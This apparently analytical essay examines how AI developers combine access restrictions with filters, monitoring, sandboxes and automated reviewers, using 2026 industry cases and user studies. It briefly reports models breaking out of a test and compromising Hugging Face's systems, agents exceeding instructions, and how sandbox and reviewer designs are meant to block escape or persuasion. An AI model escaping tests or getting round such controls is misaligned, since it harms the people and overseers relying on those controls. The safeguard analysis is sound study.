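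Both companies have relaxed filters for vetted customers while keeping or increasing the monitoring of them. This is roughly what the model of one developer implies if an identity check makes misusers rarer and makes bans last. Commercial motives could produce the same arrangement, because security researchers had complained about refusals and loosening a filter can please them, while most customers never notice monitoring unless it affects their data. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of a new monitoring system at OpenAI at about 20 per cent. The total overhead grows with use, so having fewer users would reduce both the overhead and the benefit of monitoring.

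### A payment restriction that came before a filter

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were getting its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. X first limited image generation through Grok's account on the network to paying subscribers, though free users could still make images in the separate Grok app. X turned to safeguards after restricting access, whereas Fable 5's critics wanted access restricted after a filter had failed.

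The British government objected that X had merely turned an unlawful service into a premium one. Within a week, X announced a filter to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The filter applied to subscribers too. X kept the payment requirement, arguing that it would help hold abusers accountable.

X may have hoped at first that requiring payment would make a filter unnecessary. Whether people pay is no guide to their intentions, so the restriction probably excluded harmless users at least as readily as abusers. It would improve safety mainly by linking accounts to bank cards, which could make bans or prosecutions more effective. That would make it a complement to detection, as X implied in its own argument. But regulators in several countries were already investigating or blocking Grok, so legal pressure and bad publicity are enough to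 explain why X added the filter.

### How rivals respond to one another's restraint

Companies also consider what their competitors will do. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safety measures fell behind, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. In June, according to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic said that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development, but that it would not pause alone because the least cautious developers could then catch up.

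This reasoning treats restraint as a strategic complement. If rivals hold back, Anthropic has more reason to do so, and if they press on, it has less. OpenAI has reasoned similarly about safeguards. In April 2025, it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out how it handles the most serious risks from its models. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first have to:

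- confirm that the level of risk in the world had really changed;
- announce publicly that it was making an adjustment;
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

If people blocked by OpenAI's filters turned to a rival without safeguards, the filters would be less useful. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in that case, within limits, but does not commit it to raising them when a rival becomes more careful. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

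Amodei expects restraint to spread as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives an example. Recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. In this account, when one company has safeguards, others benefit more from having them too.

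Amodei also concedes that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, and that a company needs to stay near the front to have much influence, which speeds up the whole field. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and it concerns practices that attract candidates, which may not include the ones that cost the most revenue.

Later in 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and Anthropic announced its delay at the end of November. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI then called for shared rules requiring every developer to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing agreed limits. It argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind. Unlike in February, the fear of falling behind did not keep Anthropic from acting alone, although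 its delay lasted only weeks and it hoped that others would follow.

The two companies may have influenced each other, but they also faced the same events. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how its models broke out of a test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Johnson mentions similar incidents that summer at Anthropic, Google and Meta. These incidents could have made all the companies more cautious at the same time, even if none of them cared what the others did.

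A company can also win more customers by releasing a powerful model when fewer rivals have one on sale, so restraint by some companies gives others more reason to release. This commercial motive makes access restrictions strategic substitutes, and AI companies are unlikely to dwell on it in their public statements.

### Displacement to other models

Anthropic objected to the government's order partly by arguing that people could get the same help from other models. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon researchers' report and found that GPT‑5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8 could also identify them. All eight models it tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw.

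The order removed Fable 5, which had very strict filters, but left Anthropic's other models on sale, including several that could do the tasks in the report without anyone bypassing their filters. One of Anthropic's outside partners had found that Fable 5 resisted harmful cybersecurity requests better than any other model it tested, including Opus 4.8. Someone seeking to misuse AI who switched from Fable 5 to another model would have faced weaker filters.

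The order was potentially more effective against more advanced attacks. If someone had found a universal jailbreak, Fable 5 would have given attackers abilities they could not get from any other public model. A model's marginal risk can therefore differ greatly between tasks.

Anthropic reported what misusers could have done with the alternative models, but not how many people moved to them. The 18-day ban would be a good opportunity to look for this displacement because it began suddenly on a known date. Other developers could check whether requests like those Fable 5's filters had blocked became more common on their own models after 12 June and rarer after 1 July. These checks would miss people who moved to downloadable models, since nobody sees all the requests made to those.

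Displacement also affects how companies' restrictions interact. Suppose 1,000 misusers can choose between two equally useful models. Restricting the first prevents all 1,000 cases of misuse if the second is already restricted, but none if the second is open to everyone, because all the misusers switch. Each company's restriction therefore prevents misuse only if the other has one too, which makes the restrictions strategic complements. But if anyone can download a third model that is just as useful, neither restriction prevents anything.

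In February, OpenAI predicted that many models with strong cybersecurity skills would soon be widely available from different providers, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. It gave this as a reason to get its own models to defenders first. That argument supports expanding access for vetted users rather than restricting it for everyone else. It holds even if all attackers who are refused access eventually find another supplier, because defenders still gain from a head start, as in the model by Landolt and colleagues.

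Fable 5's filters also cover distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train another model to imitate it. Anthropic worried that a rival could use distillation to build a nearly equal model and release it without adequate safeguards, which would make the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 much less useful. Filtering for distillation is a safeguard on use that complements access restrictions by delaying an unrestricted alternative.

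It also protects Anthropic's business, so safety may not be the only motive. Anthropic drew similar suspicion when it limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models. The company said it wanted to avoid speeding up the field, but critics suggested it wanted to avoid helping competitors. At first, users could not see when the limit applied, but Anthropic made this visible after protests.

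### Comparing the cases

The table sets the main cases side by side. "Substitution" means that one control became looser as another became tighter, or the reverse.

| Case | Control that changed | What followed | Looks like | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | Stronger filters | General release of a model with similar abilities | Substitution | Lower running costs, competition |
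| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Vetting for Mythos 5 | No cybersecurity filters, but the same data retention | Substitution for filters, not for monitoring | Defenders need the blocked answers more |
| US order, June 2026 | Ban on foreign users | A stricter filter, then the end of the ban | Substitution | Other promises to the government, politics |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pause on general release | More staff for safeguards | Complementarity, because the pause depends on the filters | Share listing, criticism from researchers |
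| OpenAI's Daybreak | Vetting in two tiers | Fewer refusals, closer monitoring | Substitution for filters, complementarity with monitoring | Customer complaints, liability |
| Grok, January 2026 | Payment requirement | A filter within a week | First one control, then both | Regulators, publicity |
| OpenAI's 2025 clause | Safeguards at a rival | Permission to lower its own | Strategic complements | Commercial pressure |

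Vetting and filters traded off against each other in most of these cases, but monitoring did not follow the same pattern. The cases are not independent, however, because four of the seven involve Anthropic or its models, and OpenAI built its programme for the same kind of customer at about the same time. Unannounced changes may also be missing. A developer that introduced identity checks and then let its filters weaken for everyone would probably not announce it, although this is the kind of substitution that should worry a regulator most.

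Outsiders also know little about the size of these changes, even when they know the direction. Anthropic's filters had to improve before it would release Fable 5, but outsiders cannot tell whether the improvement was just enough to offset the wider access or much more. To find out, they would need to know how much harm occurred under each combination of access and filters. The companies publish refusal rates and test results, which measure how the controls behave, but say much less about how many misusers got through.

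A developer could produce better evidence from its own users. It could randomly vary the strictness of its filters, both among users who had passed its checks and among those who had not, while keeping the filters against the most dangerous requests in place for everyone. If stricter filtering prevented fewer confirmed cases of misuse per thousand users in the vetted group than in the unvetted group, vetting and filtering would be substitutes in preventing harm. The developer could then compare false alarms in the two groups to work out whether it had loosened the filters too much or too little for vetted users.

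## Experiments and usage data on AI users

People who use AI also choose between avoidance and vigilance. Avoidance includes not using AI for medical questions, leaving confidential files out of a conversation, or refusing internet access to an agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands on a computer). Vigilance includes checking an answer against another source or watching what an agent does.

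Coding agents provide the best records of these choices, because their makers can log which actions users approve, refuse or interrupt. Experiments with chatbots are better at separating cause from effect, but most cover only vigilance.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally required users to approve most commands and file changes unless they turned on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience.

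| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise the agent differently rather than giving up on supervision. New users check each step beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If Anthropic is right, experienced users replace one form of vigilance with another, as some people may have replaced condoms with PrEP.

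Interruptions do not fully replace approvals, though. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32 per cent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). These interruptions improve the work but may do little to prevent accidents. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already deleted something that nobody can restore. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions on its public interface for software developers are irreversible.

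The comparison has other weaknesses. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have trusted it more from the start. They may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Manual approval was the default, so some newcomers may not have changed the setting yet.

On the public interface, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI system that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. We would expect this pattern if vigilance takes time at each contact and people have limited time.

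Less supervision can also be reasonable. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People have less reason to watch an agent that makes fewer mistakes, just as they have less reason to wear a mask when fewer people are infected.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

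In October 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Code users an alternative to approving the agent's actions one by one: a "sandbox" that confines its commands to chosen folders and approved internet addresses. The agent can work freely inside these limits but has to ask before going outside them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84 per cent in the company's internal use.

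This is meant to substitute avoidance for vigilance. It need not make users less safe, because many of the checks they give up guarded against things the agent can no longer do. For example, a user has little reason to check whether a command will send passwords to a stranger if the agent can't contact the stranger.

The sandbox's limits on network and file access are complements. Without the network limit, the agent could send out any file it could read. Without the file limit, it could alter the system to escape the sandbox and then reach the internet. Anthropic therefore considers each limit ineffective without the other.

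Some risk remains even when an agent's access is limited. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with any route to the internet can still leak the data it can read, and that one with permission to edit a project can still damage that project. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), the company revised its designs after failures that included leaks through permitted connections. It still favours fixed limits over relying on permission requests or the model's own safeguards alone.

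One argument for the sandbox is that people read permission requests more carefully when there are fewer of them. Anthropic has not published figures on how carefully sandbox users read the remaining requests, but a later experiment gives some idea.

### What people catch when an agent asks permission

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate does not by itself show carelessness, because if 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work. They evidently read the plans, although they may reject one because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous.

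To test how well people spot danger, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with one to run a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. They refused the command only 13.6 per cent of the time.

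The researchers also tested the same commands in "auto mode", in which a separate AI system, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the commands. The published figures show how much the two kinds of review overlapped.

| Review | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Person only | 143 |
| Automated check only | 937 |
| Both | 943 |

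A person's review stopped 143 commands on its own but only 6 more when added to the automated check, so the two are strong substitutes. If people had been as good at spotting the commands the automated check missed as the ones it caught, they would have stopped about 17 more instead of 6. The last row holds only if people would read requests just as carefully when they knew about the automated check, which the experiment did not test.

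Testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This suggests that fewer requests would help people notice the dangerous ones. However, the testers who got through many requests may have been hasty from the beginning.

We can use these figures to ask whether a sandbox makes checking more valuable. Suppose that an agent would issue 100 dangerous commands late in long sessions, and that users without a sandbox would catch 5 of them. If the sandbox makes 84 harmless and shortens the list of requests enough for users to catch 17 per cent of the remaining 16, they catch about 3. Users then catch a larger share of the dangerous commands, but their checking prevents less harm because fewer remain. At that rate, checking would prevent more harm than before only if the sandbox left at least 30 of the 100 dangerous commands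 for users to judge.

Paid testers working on someone else's code had less to lose than real users, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. But in its records of real use, many customers seem to have already stopped checking. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had created standing permissions for commands, most of them broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

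Asking users to be too vigilant can weaken both access restrictions and safeguards on use. A person tired of approving commands may grant a blanket permission, which ends the checks and widens the agent's access. Auto mode partly reverses this by suspending the broadest standing permissions while it is on.

### Does an automated check lead people to use agents more?

Anthropic made auto mode the default for several kinds of customer in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that routine actions, such as reading files, go ahead without review. An automated reviewer checks riskier actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session,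 the agent goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic reports that, at its business customers, users of auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code submissions than others. If that reflects greater use of the agent, the safeguard has reduced avoidance, as the models predict. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. If the same ratio held for all sessions, a 25 per cent increase in use would offset only part of the protection, leaving about half as much harm as before.

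That estimate is uncertain because customers chose whether to use auto mode. Those who did may already have been more productive, or may have used it for safer projects. The flagged sessions also came only from customers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

The benefit depends on how careful the user was before. In an earlier test, the automated reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. This is much safer for someone who had turned off all checks, but could be less safe for someone who read every command carefully. Anthropic says that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of critical systems.

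### Warnings and claims about accuracy

Experiments with chatbots measure several responses to a warning. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier studies by whether they measured scepticism (doubting an answer), verification (checking it) or reliance (acting on it). A warning can affect one of these without affecting the others. For example, a person may distrust an answer and still follow it because checking takes too long.

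One experiment that logged checking directly found that giving people more information about an AI's uncertainty can make them check its answers less. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people with university degrees to answer eight difficult medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no estimate of uncertainty. The others saw one for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning, or for each word.

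Showing participants estimates for each step of the reasoning reduced how often they checked outside sources. They clicked a link on 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent in the group without estimates, and searched the web on 25 per cent, compared with 34 per cent. The estimates seem to have replaced these checks, but participants who saw them did not agree with the AI more often and gave about as many correct answers.

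The other two formats did not significantly change how often people checked, but word-by-word estimates raised the share of answers that participants accepted from 67 to 73 per cent. How a developer presents uncertainty therefore matters, and a display that looks thorough may lead users to think the checking has already been done.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people about indicators of an AI's confidence. One took high confidence to mean that the system had double-checked its answer, so "I wouldn't need to do that". Others used the indicator to decide how much research to do themselves. Such indicators could therefore lead people to check less overall, or to focus their checking on the answers that need it most.

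In a larger experiment with 5,151 American AI users, Warren and colleagues showed each participant one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a confidence label or percentage, some with sources, and some with neither. The confidence indicators and the sources each slightly affected how accurate and trustworthy participants thought the chatbot was, but these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. The experiment did not measure whether participants would have checked the answer themselves.

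Sources make checking easier, but people seldom use them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) includes a user study in which people hovered over references less than 25 per cent of the time on every chatbot and clicked on them even less. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 per cent for hovering and 12 per cent for clicking. Satisfaction was high even with chatbots whose references were less accurate. References may reassure people who never open them, although the study did not compare the same answers with and without references.

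Warnings can also change whether people want to use an AI without much changing how they treat its advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels disclosing that an AI was overly agreeable, with 2,610 participants. The labels made people trust the AI less and say they were less likely to return to it, though these effects were small (0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations). The labels had only a limited effect on how far the AI's advice swayed people. If people kept using the AI anyway, a developer would want the opposite result, with users more careful about its advice rather than less willing to return.

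Results on persuasion differ too. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read a message about public policy, and telling them that an AI had written it did not significantly change its effect on their views. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning helped protect people who then talked with an AI that tried to change their beliefs. The warning may have worked better than the label because it came before the AI tried to persuade people and concerned the AI's influence, not just who had written the text.

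Visible guardrails can also make users of AI agents notice risks more often. In one task in *Are You Sure?* (2026), the strongest warning raised the share of users who perceived a risk from 6.3 to 40 per cent.

### When an unlabelled item looks safer

A safeguard that covers only some items can make people less careful with the rest. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues found that fact-checking labels on some false headlines made unlabelled headlines seem more accurate, presumably because readers assumed that someone had checked those too. They called this the implied truth effect.

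Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether AI labels do the same. They showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve posts, half with real photographs and half with images made or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading", on three of the six AI images. Participants then judged whether the events in the images had really happened.

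Both labels made people less likely to believe the labelled images, by about 0.27 standard deviations. They also made people slightly more likely to believe the unlabelled ones, by 0.057 standard deviations. Much of this increase may have been justified, since it was clearer for real photographs than for unlabelled AI images, where it was too small to distinguish from zero.

Even if the effect on unlabelled AI images is real, labelling can reduce the number of people fooled. On a scale from 0 to 1, labels lowered belief in labelled AI images by about 0.09 and raised belief in unlabelled ones by about 0.01. With these figures, labelling reduces total belief in AI images if a platform labels more than about a tenth of them. The threshold might be lower in practice, because people who rarely see labels may not draw conclusions when a label is missing.

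*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* supports the basic finding with two larger experiments on a total of 11,044 people. Labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. The labels also reduced belief in posts that made true claims.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, studied this confusion between an image's origin and the truth of the claim beside it. They asked 1,354 people in Europe and the United States to judge true and false news posts, some with AI images and some with human-made ones. Labels helped people reject false claims with AI images. But people who saw labels were also more likely to reject true claims with AI images and to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall, they were slightly worse than people who saw no labels at telling true claims from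 false ones.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues considered whether labels would make people examine every post more carefully, but their results did not support this. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) did not support it either. In that experiment with 3,861 British adults, an AI label made an article seem less accurate but did not raise general concern about misinformation. Participants seem to have used labels as a shortcut rather than as a reminder to think.

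These experiments tested images and news, not chatbot answers. If the effect carries over, a developer that flags some doubtful answers could lead users to check the others less. The flags would still help if they covered most of the errors, but users would be more likely to miss any unflagged errors.

### Whether people who avoid AI also check it more

A survey could show whether people who keep AI away from more tasks do more or less checking of its work on the others. It would have to cover both habits in the same people, but most surveys of AI users cover only checking.

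Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least once a month. Of these, 947 checked its answers some of the time, 39 never did, and 14 always did. But the researchers excluded 1,586 people for using AI less than once a month. Some of them probably avoided AI because they distrusted it, and the researchers didn't ask how carefully they checked its answers when they did use it.

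Even a survey that measured both habits could mislead, because generally cautious people may do both. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time, while a browser extension recorded the web pages they visited. Some checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots.

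Suppose that cautious users would check 80 per cent of answers and trusting users 20 per cent. If the cautious users then stop using AI for their finances, they check only 70 per cent of the remaining answers. A survey would show that people who avoid AI for financial questions check far more than people who don't, so the two habits would look like complements, even though avoiding AI for some questions made the cautious users check less. The American vaccination study has the same problem.

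Researchers can also misread a fall in the overall rate of checking if people check according to the stakes. A quarter of the participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) described doing this, and several skipped checks on simple or unimportant questions. A hypothetical user might ask two health questions and eight trivia questions a day, and check 90 per cent of the health answers and 10 per cent of the trivia answers, or 26 per cent overall. If the user stops asking AI about health, the overall rate falls to 10 per cent, although the user is as careful with each kind of question as before. Researchers therefore have to compare checking on the same kinds of task.

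### A two-by-two trial

No published experiment appears to have varied both users' access to AI and the safeguards on it. Such an experiment would need four groups (restricted access, safeguards, both and neither) to measure the effect of each protection with and without the other. A coding agent would be a good subject because researchers can restrict its access precisely and record every action.

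The participants would be programmers working for several weeks on copies of their own company's projects. Researchers would randomly assign each programmer either an agent with wide access or one in a sandbox, and separately randomize whether the agent had an automated check. They would tell participants which protections their agent had because, as in the PrEP trials, hiding a protection would make it impossible to measure how people respond to it.

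Participants would choose which tasks to give the agent from a list that ranged from correcting spelling to changing a payments database. The tasks they kept for themselves would measure avoidance. To measure vigilance, the researchers would plant a few permission requests that looked dangerous but did nothing when approved. These would have to reach participants in all four groups, even when the sandbox or the automated check would normally stop them. Otherwise, participants in the more protected groups would see fewer or different requests, and the researchers could not compare how carefully each group read them.

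The researchers would also count the harmful actions that got through. The following invented figures show harmful actions per 1,000 sessions if users stay equally careful in every group.

| | No automated check | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Wide access | 40 | 10 |
| Sandbox | 12 | 3 |

The automated check prevents 30 harmful actions when access is wide but only 9 in a sandbox, so the check and the sandbox are substitutes, as two barriers in a row usually are. If the group with both had 6 harmful actions instead, something would have weakened the combined protection. The planted requests and the users' choice of tasks would help to show why. Users might have stopped reading requests, or handed over riskier work because they felt safe. If they had done neither, the sandbox and the check were probably failing to stop the same actions.

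Random assignment would rule out general caution as an explanation. Comparing how often people with and without the sandbox caught the planted requests would show whether restricted access changes vigilance. Comparing the tasks people handed over with and without the automated check would show whether the check changes avoidance.

The trial would need about 6,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that one protection changes the other's effect by 5 percentage points. This assumes that each person sees one planted request and that people catch about 14 per cent of these requests, as the paid testers did. Showing each person several requests would reduce the number of people needed, but those who spotted one might start looking for others.
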